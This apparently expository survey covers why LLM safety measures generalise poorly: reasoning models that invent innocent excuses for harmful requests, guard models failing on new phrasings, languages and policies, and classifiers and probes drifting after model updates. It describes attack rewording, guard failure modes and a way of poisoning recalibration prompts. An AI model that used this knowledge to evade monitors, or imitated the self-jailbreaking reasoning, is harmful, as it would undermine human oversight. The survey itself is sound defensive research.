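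Training a model to reason at length can weaken refusals in another way. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) compared several open-weight models with versions that developers had trained to reason about subjects such as maths and code. The original models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests, while the reasoning versions did so for between 60% and 95%. The threshold for counting an answer as harmful was low, at 2 on a scale from 1 (completely safe) to 5, so these rates probably include some mildly harmful answers.

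In roughly 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, the model's reasoning included an innocent explanation that the user never gave, such as that someone asking how to steal customers' card details was a security tester. In more than 85% of these cases, the reasoning also correctly identified the request as harmful. Yong and Bach had one model rewrite the sentences containing these excuses until the excuse was gone. The original sentences had shifted its internal vectors towards compliance, but the rewritten ones had almost no effect.

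This may be why training on maths did much more damage here than in most of Cao and colleagues' tests. Their maths data consisted of short word problems, which give the model little chance to learn the long reasoning in which such excuses can appear.

Adding as few as 50 examples of reasoning about safety policies to the training data restored refusals to over 95% in one 7-billion-parameter model, without reducing its scores in maths and science. Excuses still appeared in the reasoning behind about 37% of its safe answers, but it refused anyway. Yong and Bach tested mainly in English, so it is unclear how well the repair works in other languages.

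*Lost in Refusal* (2026) recommends that, after harmless fine-tuning, developers repeat their safety tests in every language the product serves, including those absent from the fine-tuning data. It also suggests adding a few dozen of the original model's own refusals to that data. Developers who do this should then check how many harmless requests the model has started to refuse.

### Reasoning about a written policy

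The examples that Yong and Bach added follow an approach that OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced. In earlier methods, a written policy helped people or models to label answers, but the model in training saw only the results and had to infer the policy from them. Deliberative alignment teaches it the policy itself:

1. OpenAI first trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without safety data.
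2. It then puts the relevant policy in the system prompt and has a model reason about a request and answer it.
3. A judge with access to the policy filters out poor examples.
4. OpenAI removes the policy from the remaining examples and trains the model on them, so that it learns to recall the policy unaided.
5. In a final round of feedback, a judge that can see the policy scores new answers.

This could address both of the causes Wei and colleagues identified. The model may recognise a conflict before it starts to answer, and a principle may apply to a type of request that no example covered. In one published case, OpenAI's o1 decoded a disguised request, identified it as an attempt to get around the policy and refused. OpenAI reported strong results on unfamiliar kinds of request, but its announcement gives no figures for them.

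Smaller models have benefited less. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, trained two 8-billion-parameter models in three ways on about 500 harmful requests. The answers were plain refusals, reasoning from detailed rules, or reasoning from a simple principle and example cases. The researchers then used an automated attack that rewords requests, which succeeded at these rates:

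| Training | Llama-3-8B | Deepthought-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 44.4% | 84.0% |
| Plain refusals | 37.1% | 51.4% |
| Detailed rules | 38.0% | 79.9% |
| Simple principle and cases | 30.5% | 78.6% |

Cases worked better than detailed rules on both models. Plain refusals gave Deepthought by far the best protection, but they also made both models refuse many harmless requests. Only putting the detailed rules in the prompt reduced the attack's success against Deepthought to 55.8% but raised it against Llama to 78.3%. Jin and colleagues suggest that a long list of rules draws a model's attention to the listed dangers and away from others.

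Another way to test generalization is to split a harmful aim into fragments across a long text, so that the model has to infer it. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tests a model trained on STAR-1, the collection from which Yong and Bach took their 50 examples. The model gave no unsafe answers when requests stated the harmful aim directly, but 45% of its answers were unsafe when it had to infer the aim. A model with a different kind of safety training, SafePATH, gave unsafe answers in 18% of these cases. After safety training, the STAR-1 model refused 36.4% of harmless requests and the SafePATH model refused 41.2%, up from 1.6% before.

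Part of the difficulty may be that models keep their old tendencies after learning the new reasoning. Pathmanathan and Huang found that unsafe answers from their policy-trained models stayed closer to what the models would have produced before that training. They used this to choose the safest of eight answers, which reduced attack success by an average of 28% to 35% on three benchmarks. The method requires writing eight answers instead of one, and it lowered average scores on tests of maths and general knowledge by 7.6% and 11.4%.

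The strongest evidence that teaching a model the reasons for good behaviour can work comes from Kutasov and colleagues' experiments on Claude Sonnet 4. The model originally behaved harmfully 22% of the time in fictional dilemmas. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour in similar dilemmas reduced the rate only to 15%. When the examples also explained the values behind the behaviour, the rate fell to about 3%.

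A much smaller set of examples worked just as well, even though in these the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. The resulting model also did better in a broader audit than models trained on dilemmas like those in the test, which suggests that it had learned more than how to pass the test. Earlier training matters too. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that models given the same alignment training could end up with different values if they had first been trained on documents about different written specifications.

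Kutasov and colleagues used dilemmas to test whether Claude would do harm in pursuit of a goal. A model that passes these tests could still answer a user's harmful request if it is worded in an unfamiliar way.

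## Guard models on inputs unlike their training data

Guard models have the same weakness that Wei and colleagues found in trained refusals. They can process many more kinds of text than their safety examples cover, and they are most reliable on text that resembles those examples.

### How a guard model is built

Nandwana, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, describe how the online games platform Roblox built its own guard:

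1. Roblox started from a written list of 25 kinds of forbidden content. Some are on most such lists, such as terrorism and hate speech, while others matter mainly to the platform, such as directing users to other sites.
2. A language model read this policy and wrote requests that might break it, and three small models answered them.
3. Other models labelled each exchange as a violation or not. The team compared their labels with those of GPT-4o, which had caught 90% of the violations marked by human experts and wrongly flagged 9% of the acceptable exchanges.
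4. The team added three public datasets, which brought the total to 384,233 examples, and fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on them.

With most guards, a threshold then turns a score into the verdict.

A guard model learns from examples of listed harms, so it may miss a harm that isn't on the list. *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of ShieldGemma-9B, a Google guard trained on four categories: dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual content. It failed to flag a message from someone who planned to live secretly in an abandoned ski lodge without paying rent, which the test counted as criminal planning.

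Fine-tuning rewards any feature that separates the safe examples from the unsafe ones, however superficial. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) gave guard models requests a few words at a time. The scores often jumped to near certainty that the request was unsafe as soon as a phrase such as "credit card details" appeared, before the rest of the sentence could change its meaning. The guard model WildGuard passed only 77% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a mosquito.

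The threshold can also be wrong for new data. Studies of guards usually report F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. If a guard catches 90% of harmful items (recall) but only 30% of the items it flags are harmful (precision), its F1 is 45 out of 100. Precision falls when harmful items are rarer, so F1 falls too.

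On ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot prompts, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones more reliably than Lek and colleagues' own guard did. But at the usual threshold of 0.5, its F1 was only 68.9, compared with 77.6 for theirs, because that threshold was a poor cutoff for its scores.

### Ten guard models and 145 new prompts

Young (2025) provides figures on unfamiliar inputs in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*. Young gave ten public guard models 1,445 English prompts, once each. Published datasets supplied 1,300 of the prompts, and the other 145 were new. The new ones mostly present a harmful request as ordinary business or research.

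Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest overall accuracy, but it classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and only 33.8% of the new ones. IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B had the smallest drop, 6.5 points, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

These figures overstate the effect of novelty for some models, because the two sets contain different proportions of harmful prompts. About 62% of the public prompts are harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones. A guard that passes almost everything will therefore do worse on the new set even if it is equally bad at spotting harm in both. Young's separate totals for harmful and harmless prompts make it possible to estimate how much harm each guard caught:

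| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful caught, public | Harmful caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

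The last two columns are ranges because the totals don't show how each guard handled the ten harmless prompts in the new set. The ranges also depend on the totals being right, although the sources Young lists contain 100 more harmless prompts than the total includes.

Qwen3Guard's performance still falls sharply by this measure, but Llama Guard's 26-point drop almost disappears. Llama Guard missed nearly four in five harmful prompts in both sets.

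The new prompts were also harder, because Young wrote them to sound legitimate, whereas the public sets contain many blunt requests and well-known jailbreaks. Some of the new prompts are barely harmful. In one published example, a customer pleads for a refund after the return period has ended, which is a matter for the shop's rules rather than a general safety filter. The set is also small, so the margin of error is about 8 points.

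Young suggests that some guards may have been trained on the public prompts. This is plausible, since the prompts were available online, but Young infers it from the drop and acknowledges that the study can't prove it. Rewording the public prompts without changing the requests would be a better test, because it would keep the difficulty about the same.

Young recommends Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B as a possible choice against new attacks because its accuracy fell little. But it caught only about half of the harmful prompts in each set and wrongly flagged 34% of the harmless ones. An operator would do better to compare how many harmful and harmless new prompts each guard blocks than to compare drops in accuracy.

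The same Granite model also answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 11.1% of its responses, and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B did so in 13.6%. One of them wrote a fake news article on request. Young's explanation is that both models were chat assistants before they were guards, and that some prompts bring back the old behaviour. A program counted these failures by looking for long, conversational replies, and Young checked only a sample by hand.

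A customer would not normally see such an answer, because the operator's software checks the guard's output for a label. If the software finds no label, it may let the request through. Operators can prevent this by blocking any request for which the guard returns no valid label.

### New rules and new subjects

A guard can also fail on ordinary text if the operator's rules differ from those it learned. Nandwana and colleagues tested this with 2,872 exchanges labelled by Roblox's policy experts. Several guards that do well on public tests had F1 scores below 30: 25.9 for BingoGuard, 23.6 for NemoGuard, 15.1 for WildGuard and 3.5 for Llama Guard 3. GPT-4o scored 66.3 and Roblox's own guard scored 79.6.

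Roblox built both the test and the winning model, and its advantage came mostly from training on its own rules. When Nandwana and colleagues trained their guard without the examples generated from Roblox's policy, its F1 fell to 20.3. On a dataset from OpenAI, the full Roblox guard scored 70.3, behind Llama Guard 3's 79.4. The other guards' low scores on Roblox's test therefore don't show that they apply their own rules badly. Llama Guard's rules, for example, don't prohibit a message inviting a player to another website.

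The usual tests can't reveal this problem. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that developers have trained and tested the Llama Guard models on the same list of harms.

Tests based on laws and professional rules show similar gaps. In Kang and colleagues' comparison of 19 filters, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 62 to 66 on social media rules, but only 5.3 on examples based on the EU's AI Act and 6.0 on examples based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The older Llama Guard 2 scored 47.8 and 64.4 on the same two laws, so a newer version of a guard can be worse at a particular task. Microsoft's filter scored below 5 in every field except social media, which is unsurprising because it grades only four kinds of harm. Language models wrote the examples, so the exact scores may not carry over to real conversations.

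*Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether one guard trained on every category of harm is enough. For this test, nine datasets were combined into GuardZoo, a collection of 32,460 conversations with 15 categories of harm. Three language models proposed labels, and people chose the label in the 12,327 cases where the models disagreed.

Without further training, Qwen3Guard-8B had an F1 of 80.2 at telling safe conversations from unsafe ones, but its average F1 across categories was only 26.6 when it had to name the kind of harm. Much of that difference came from unfamiliar category names, since fine-tuning on GuardZoo raised the average to 70.5.

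Mo and colleagues argue that the remaining errors arise partly because different threats need different criteria. For example, an AI agent that deletes emails without permission breaks a rule, but its actions may look nothing like hate speech or a cyberattack. They trained a small specialist guard for each of five areas and compared the specialists with general guards. On agent safety, a 0.6-billion-parameter specialist scored 94.4, while an 8-billion-parameter general guard scored 83.1. On social risks, however, the large general guard scored 74.2 and the specialist 70.7.

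### Languages other than English

For Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026), in *UbuntuGuard*, 155 experts from six African countries supplied questions on subjects such as health, law and religion. GPT-5 turned these into rules for an assistant, and other models wrote conversations that followed or broke the rules. The researchers then translated everything into ten African languages. The F1 scores of some of the 15 models they tested were:

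| Model | All in English | Conversation translated | Conversation and rules translated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| CultureGuard-8B, multilingual | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| PolyGuard-7B, multilingual | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20B, reads the rules | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120B, reads the rules | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general-purpose | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |

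Most models did worse when the conversation was in an African language. PolyGuard, which is unrelated to Kang and colleagues' test, did about as well as before, but its performance was already low. Both gpt-oss-safeguard models did even worse when the rules were translated too, so operators using either one are probably better off keeping the rules in English.

Google Translate produced the translations, and its errors may account for some of the losses. Abdullahi and colleagues removed pairs with low quality scores and dropped one language, Tumbuka. But native speakers checked samples in only four languages, and just 39 test items remained in Nyanja.

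Training guard models in several languages helps considerably. *CultureGuard* (2025) compared an English-trained NVIDIA guard with a multilingual version built on the same underlying model. On harmful prompts in several languages, the English-trained guard had an average F1 score of 63.9 and the multilingual one 85.2. The test came from the same project as the multilingual guard and may have favored it, but that is unlikely to explain the whole improvement, because PolyGuard, which came from a different project, scored 84.9. A developer that can train on only a few languages should probably choose ones with plentiful data. *CREST* (2025) found that training on such languages, including Hindi, carried over to other Indian languages better than training on languages with little data, such as Sindhi.

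Models' own refusals can be less reliable in English than in other languages. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 configurations of closed models in ten languages, and 22 of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data.

### Specialists, varied formats and reasoning

Mo and colleagues combined their specialists with a router, a model that decides which of them should examine each conversation. On conversations from familiar sources, the full system was barely better than a single fine-tuned Qwen3Guard-8B (F1 of 91.5 versus 91.3). The router may have reduced the specialists' advantage by choosing the wrong ones.

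They also kept two datasets out of training. On these, the routed system scored 66.3 and a single fine-tuned Llama Guard 3 scored 66.1, while the single Qwen3Guard-8B fell to 36.9. Routing helped more with naming the type of harm, where the routed system scored 53.0 over all labels and Llama Guard scored 46.4.

Part of the fall in F1 comes from the smaller share of harmful conversations in the held-out sets. The published accuracy and F1 figures imply that this share was at most 24%, compared with at least 57% in the familiar test conversations. Even so, Qwen3Guard-8B caught at most about 35% of the harmful conversations in the held-out sets. Lek and colleagues tested it on the same two datasets without the extra fine-tuning and measured F1 scores of 68.9 and 68.5. They used the datasets' original labels, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that fine-tuning a guard on new examples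 can weaken it on other data.

Another remedy is to show the guard the same harm in several formats. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *UNIGUARD*, took 1,000 cases and presented each one as a prompt, a reply, a conversation, a record of an agent's actions and a record of several agents working together. They trained a small version of Qwen3Guard to give matching cases similar internal vectors. They then compared its F1 with that of other guards on agent records and on two tests of compliance with written rules:

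| Guard or model | Agent records (ATBench) | Written rules (PolicyGuardBench) | Written rules (DynaBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-0.6B, before training | 9.8 | 4.3 | 56.7 |
| UniGuard-0.6B, after training | 66.4 | 64.8 | 74.9 |
| AgentDoG-4B, built for agent records | 71.1 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| PolicyGuard-4B, built for written rules | 7.1 | 87.6 | 72.0 |
| DynaGuard-4B, built for written rules | 60.5 | 59.3 | 75.5 |
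| GPT-5.2, general-purpose | 66.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |

Each specialised guard beat the other guards on the kind of test it was built for. PolicyGuard did very well on its own benchmark but missed nearly everything in agent records. UniGuard improved a lot for so little training data, and its F1 on ordinary prompts and replies changed by only about a point. Its confidence also matched its accuracy more closely, which helps an operator who sends uncertain cases to human reviewers. However, UniGuard had trained on synthetic agent records in a different layout, so the test's agent records were only partly new to it.

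Zheng and colleagues tried a third approach and trained their guard, RSafe, to reason before giving its verdict. On WildGuardTest, a dataset it had not trained on, RSafe had an F1 of 77.2, the same as Llama Guard. It did better on prompts disguised to get past a filter, with 66.8 against 60.9, but worse on plain ones. When RSafe was also given the test's list of harm categories, its overall F1 rose to 82.3. Llama Guard did not get that list, so the second comparison is less fair, but the increase suggests that knowing the categories helped more than reasoning alone.

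### Does the guard use the rules it is given?

A guard that reads the policy each time it runs should let an operator change the rules without retraining. The phone company could write "the assistant may discuss only billing" and later add handsets. The English results in *UbuntuGuard* look promising, since gpt-oss-safeguard-20B scored 97.3 when given rules written for each case. But several general-purpose models scored slightly higher, so the ability to read rules may matter more than specialised safety training. Guards with fixed categories were at a disadvantage because the test measured compliance with rules they were not built to apply.

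Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) tested in *LPG* whether such guards base their verdicts on the rules. They took conversations that broke a rule and deleted only that rule from the policy, so that the correct verdict changed from unsafe to safe. DynaGuard-8B, a guard designed to read policies, changed its verdict only 36% of the time. Qwen3-4B, a general-purpose model half its size, did so 64% of the time, and 82% when it reasoned first.

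Changing the order of the rules, which should not matter, also reduced DynaGuard's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2%, while the reasoning model's stayed at about 77%. DynaGuard had apparently learned general ideas about harm, and perhaps where the important rule usually appears, and relied on them even when given a different policy.

Reasoning therefore seems to help a guard apply unfamiliar rules, even though it did little for RSafe's overall score when the rules stayed the same. However, Chegini and colleagues found that their reasoning guard missed far more harm under a strict limit on false positives. Reasoning is also slow. Li and colleagues trained a guard to do most of its reasoning in internal vectors instead of words, and it ran about 11 times faster than the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. Its accuracy averaged 84.5%, but it was tested on the kinds of data it had trained on.

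An operator can run the deletion test on its own guard before relying on it. If the phone company removes the billing-only rule and the guard still blocks questions about handsets, the guard isn't following the company's policy. Adding a new rule may then have just as little effect.

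## When inputs or models change after deployment

A guard that applies the operator's rules well at launch can get worse without anyone editing it. Customers may start writing about different things, or the company may replace the model the guard depends on. These changes affect every conversation at once, unlike instruction drift, which happens within a single conversation.

### Errors without an error message

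When a safety classifier misses a harmful message, it raises no error and returns "safe", the same output it gives for a harmless message. The mistake is found only when someone reads the message and labels it correctly. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, points out that such labels rarely arrive in real time. A classifier whose accuracy has dropped from 95% to 80% can therefore run for days or weeks before a periodic test reveals the problem.

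Counting blocked messages is a poor substitute for labels. Suppose the phone company's guard checks 10,000 messages a day, 50 of them harmful. It catches 45 and wrongly flags 100 harmless messages, so it flags 145. If people change how they word harmful requests and the guard catches only 25, the total falls to 125. Daily totals of this size can easily vary by a dozen or more anyway, and a lower total could also mean that people sent fewer harmful requests.

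Few collections of prompts record when people wrote them, as *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) notes, so some of the clearest measurements of gradual change come from other kinds of classifier. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), researchers trained a malware detector on the first three months of a 14-month collection and set its threshold to flag 0.1% of harmless files. Its AUROC, the chance that a harmful file scores higher than a harmless one, never fell below 0.9986, but its false positive rate reached 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. Malware families absent from the training data became much more common, and the detector caught 70% to 96% of these, compared with 97% to 99% of the familiar ones. Monthly retraining raised overall detection in the last two months from 96.2% to 99.5%.

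Change can do much more damage than this. In *From Competition to Collaboration* (2026), the AUROC of a classifier that predicted engagement with questions on an online forum fell from about 0.76 to below 0.45 in a year, which is worse than random guessing. Retraining it every quarter recovered much of the loss. Neither of these classifiers filters a chatbot, so a safety filter may degrade at a different rate.

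An operator that uses a vendor's filter also depends on the vendor not changing it. The review *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites evidence that toxicity scores from Perspective API, an online service, varied enough between evaluation periods to change how models ranked. An operator can detect such changes by sending the same stored messages to the service every week and comparing the scores.

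### A collapse produced with artificial noise

A model update can also shift the model's internal vectors. This representation drift causes errors in classifiers that read those vectors. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports that even very small changes can make such a classifier useless.

Researchers trained simple classifiers to recognise toxic comments from the internal vectors of two small Qwen models, using a balanced set of 10,000 online comments. They then ran the original classifiers on vectors they had altered artificially, mainly by adding random noise, rather than on vectors from updated models.

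Without noise, the classifiers' AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.90. It fell only slightly while the drift stayed below 1% on the paper's scale, but above 2% the classifiers were close to guessing. Accuracy fell to 51.7%, while average confidence fell only from 85% to 73%, so an operator that tracked only average confidence would have seen a modest dip. In 72% of their errors, the classifiers were more than 80% confident.

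However, "2%" makes the noise sound much smaller than it was. Sahoo and colleagues scaled each vector to a length of 1, and the vectors from one model contained 896 numbers. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.02 for each number separately, so its total length was about

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

That is 60% of the vector's length, enough to turn it by about 31 degrees, but the paper gives the angle as roughly 1 degree.

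Sahoo and colleagues also tried pushing every vector in the same direction, in which case 2% does mean about 1 degree. They report that this also brought the AUROC close to chance at the largest magnitudes. This is hard to explain, because the same push should move every score by about the same amount and leave their order almost unchanged.

Random noise is also a poor model of an update. It changes each comment's vector independently, whereas a real update applies the same new weights to every comment, so similar comments tend to move together. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently and list the typical size of real drift among their "critical unknowns". Their experiment is good evidence that confidence can stay high while accuracy collapses, but it can't show how often an update would cause this.

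### What real updates do

In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open-weight models to detect harmful requests, private information and two other properties, then applied the same probes to updated versions of the models. The 2,520 tests covered different updates, layers and training runs.

Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it needs fewer resources to run, did little damage. The AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in at most 3.3% of tests for any method, and never dropped below 0.70. Fine-tuning caused a fall that large in 43% to 54% of tests and left the AUROC below 0.70 in 13.75%. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast on another small model. The AUROC typically fell by only 0.04 to 0.06 after fine-tuning, though, so real updates did much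 less damage than the artificial noise.

The fine-tuned models still contained most of the information that the probes needed. When Duan trained new probes on a sample of the updated models, they typically recovered 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also tested a repair that needed fewer resources, which was to run the same unlabelled texts through the old and new models, then calculate how to convert the new vectors back into the old form. This worked in all 111 tests where a probe needed repair, although a repair counted as successful if it recovered just half of the loss or brought the AUROC above 0.70.

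A good AUROC does not mean that the filter still makes the right decisions, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update adds 0.1 to every score, the order stays the same, but some harmless prompts that were just below the threshold are now above it.

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured this effect on publicly released models. They set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts before the update, then left both the probe and the threshold alone. Four of their 18 comparisons show how much the results varied:

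| Update | False positives | Recall before and after | AUROC before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base model to assistant | Rose about 15-fold | 39.6%, 79.1% | 0.917, 0.911 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base models | Roughly tripled | 42.0%, 57.0% | 0.916, 0.916 |
| Qwen2 7B to Qwen2.5 7B, assistants | About the same | 74.3%, 69.7% | 0.979, 0.975 |
| Mistral 7B assistant, version 0.1 to 0.2 | Fell by about 95% | 73.8%, 36.5% | 0.978, 0.973 |

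The first Mistral update raised the false positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%, which the operator would probably learn from customer complaints. The second update halved the probe's recall. The operator could miss that change, because customers are unlikely to complain when a filter blocks too little.

False positives at least doubled in ten of the 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. Eight of those ten came from a group in which most updates turned a base model into an assistant, a bigger change than most operators would make after launch. The other nine comparisons were mostly between finished assistants or late stages of training, and only three of them showed changes that large in either direction. The two groups also differed in how the researchers fed prompts to the models, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference.

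Shire and Kim found that an operator can correct the false positive rate by running 1,000 prompts known to be harmless through the updated model and moving the threshold so that it again flags 1% of them. In the nine comparisons where they report this repair, it brought the average false positive rate to within 2% of its target. The method needs no new labels, but it cannot restore recall if the update has made harmful and harmless prompts harder to tell apart. Converting the vectors back, as Duan did, was less reliable, often preserving the AUROC but leaving the false positive rate well off target.

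The stored prompts also have to be harmless. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, at most ten may reach the threshold. If someone adds ten harmful prompts with very high scores, those ten fill that quota, and the threshold rises above the score of every harmless prompt. In Shire and Kim's tests, the probes then caught only 0.6% to 1.7% of harmful prompts.

An operator that switches to a very different model may have to collect labelled examples and train a new probe. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) explores how to avoid this by using unlabelled text to match the two models, and finds that very simple probes transfer best. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that probes can also transfer to distilled models, but Shire and Kim note that those probes flagged more harmless prompts that sounded harmful. The operator therefore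 needs to check the threshold even when the probe transfers.

### Comparing old and new scores

An operator can't see a classifier's accuracy in live traffic, but can detect a change by comparing recent scores with a reference sample from when the classifier was known to work.

For any value x, let F(x) be the share of scores at or below x. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two samples' shares:

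D = maximum over x of |F_new(x) − F_ref(x)|

Suppose 80% of the reference scores are below 0.2, but only 50% of the latest scores are. The gap at 0.2 is 0.30, so D is at least 0.30. It could be larger if the samples differ more at another value.

Two samples from unchanged traffic also differ a little by chance. If each contains n scores, D exceeds the following limit only about 5% of the time:

1.36 × √(2/n)

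For two windows of 100 scores, the limit is about 0.19, so a gap of 0.30 would be strong evidence of a change.

That limit is meant for a single comparison. An operator who repeats the comparison after every message is more likely to see a large gap by chance, so the limit needs to be higher. Leong ran the monitor on 50 streams of unchanged traffic, recorded the largest D in each, and set the limit at the value that 97% of these maximums stayed below. In one test with 100 reference scores, the limit was 0.292, so a gap of 0.30 would only just set off the alarm. With 500 reference scores, it fell to 0.187, because a larger sample varies less by chance.

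### What the alarm detects

Leong tested this monitor on four classifiers, including Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. The tests covered five kinds of change, such as paraphrased requests and requests in Singlish, a variety of English spoken in Singapore. Each of the 800 test streams contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones. A run counted as a success if the alarm went off after the change and stayed silent on a matching stream with no change.

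By this measure the monitor succeeded in 86.8% of runs. With windows of 100 scores, the alarm came an average of about 40 inputs after the change. This delay depended on both the change and the classifier. For paraphrased requests, it was about 28 inputs with one small classifier and 70 with Llama Guard. The monitor eventually raised an alarm in every changed stream, so all the failures were alarms that came too early or on unchanged traffic.

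These results don't measure how well the monitor detects a loss of accuracy. The changed prompts were mostly harmful and the reference prompts were all harmless, so even a perfect classifier would have scored them differently and set off the alarm. The monitor can also stay silent when a classifier is failing. Leong also streamed 22 attacks that had already fooled one of the classifiers, and the monitor on that classifier missed them in 38 of 40 runs. Most of these attacks scored like harmless prompts, so there was little difference for the monitor to detect.

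Real traffic also rarely switches to harmful requests all at once. In a simulation, changed prompts had to make up at least 20% of the traffic before the monitor detected them 80% of the time. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate when changed prompts made up only 4% of the traffic, but it took about 930 inputs. Leong could not establish how reliable CUSUM is on varied traffic, because it raised false alarms on nearly every stream in one run and on only 6.6% of streams in another.

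Varied traffic also caused trouble for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov monitor. When Leong added code, creative writing and longer conversations to the harmless prompts, the share of unchanged streams that set off a false alarm rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the limit using the mixed traffic lowered this to 2.6%. The phone company should therefore take its reference scores from its own customers, including those who write long complaints or paste in whole bills.

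After a model update, the operator can rerun its stored harmless prompts and count how many now exceed the threshold. This works better than comparing whole distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. Shire and Kim compared the two methods on 156 combinations of an update and a model layer. The count flagged 93.6% of the damaging changes and cleared 88.6% of the others. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test flagged 96.6% but cleared only 54.3%. A check based on AUROC flagged 1.9% of the damaging changes.

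Rerunning stored prompts can't reveal a change in what customers write, because the prompts stay the same. To detect such a change, someone has to label recent messages. If one message in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 will probably contain none, so reviewers should also look at messages that scored just below the threshold.

### When the monitor returns nothing

Replacing the monitor can cause a silent failure too. Suppose an operator uses a language model to rate each message from 0 to 1. The answer is a single number, so the operator limits replies to 16 tokens to save money. The operator later switches to a reasoning model, whose hidden reasoning counts towards the same limit. The new model spends all 16 tokens on reasoning and returns an empty reply.

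Leong tested this with three reasoning models, o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 50 harmless and 50 adversarial prompts. With a limit of 16 tokens, none returned a valid score. With 500 tokens, they returned 299 valid scores out of 300, and those scores perfectly separated the harmless prompts from the adversarial ones.

Limits between these extremes are riskier, because they can work on ordinary messages and fail on dangerous ones. For o3, Leong fitted the chance of a valid score at a limit of T tokens with the curve

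P(T) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(T − T₅₀)))

where T₅₀ is the limit at which half of the replies are valid and k controls how steeply the curve rises. T₅₀ was 46 tokens for simple harmless prompts and 117 for harmful prompts with attack text added. At a limit of 59 tokens, the fitted curves give a valid score for about 90% of the harmless prompts but only 6% of the harmful ones. The harmful prompts differed in length and in the added text, so harmfulness itself may not be what made the model reason for longer.

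The effect of an empty reply depends on how the operator's software handles it. Leong's program counted it as a score of 1, the most dangerous rating, so 12 of 31 models at first appeared to rate every message unsafe. Software that treats an empty reply as safe would instead let every message through without reporting an error.

Leong proposes treating an empty reply as a failure of the monitor, never as a verdict. The operator's software could try again with a higher limit, then block the message or send it to a person if there is still no score. The operator should also track how often empty replies occur, because a sudden rise would reveal the problem without any labels.

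### Retraining on selected examples

An operator who knows that a filter has fallen behind has to decide what to retrain it on. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied this in *DriftGuard* with a small classifier for toxic comments. In one test, they trained it on older comments from Civil Comments, a public collection, and tested it on comments from 2017. In the second, they trained it on a different set of online comments and tested it on DynaHate, a collection of hate speech that people wrote to fool classifiers.

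Their system can trigger retraining when it detects a change in any of the following: the comments' overall wording, attacks on people's identity, the classifier's uncertainty, its toxicity ratings, and how many toxic comments it misses. On Civil Comments, the overall wording barely changed, and its drift score of 0.08 was too low to raise an alarm, which required 0.30. But the share of comments that attacked someone's identity rose by 3.25 percentage points, and the classifier missed more toxic comments.

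The system then retrains the classifier on 800 recent examples, chosen mostly for being difficult. About 60% are toxic comments that it is likely to miss, including attacks on identity where the data labels them. Another 25% are harmless comments that it is likely to flag, which discourages it from calling everything toxic. The rest are comments it is unsure about. Xin and colleagues compared this with retraining on 800 random examples, half toxic and half harmless:

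| Test | Retraining | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | None | 84.5% | 81.5% |
| Civil Comments | Random examples | 85.0% | 82.4% |
| Civil Comments | Selected examples | 87.8% | 83.3% |
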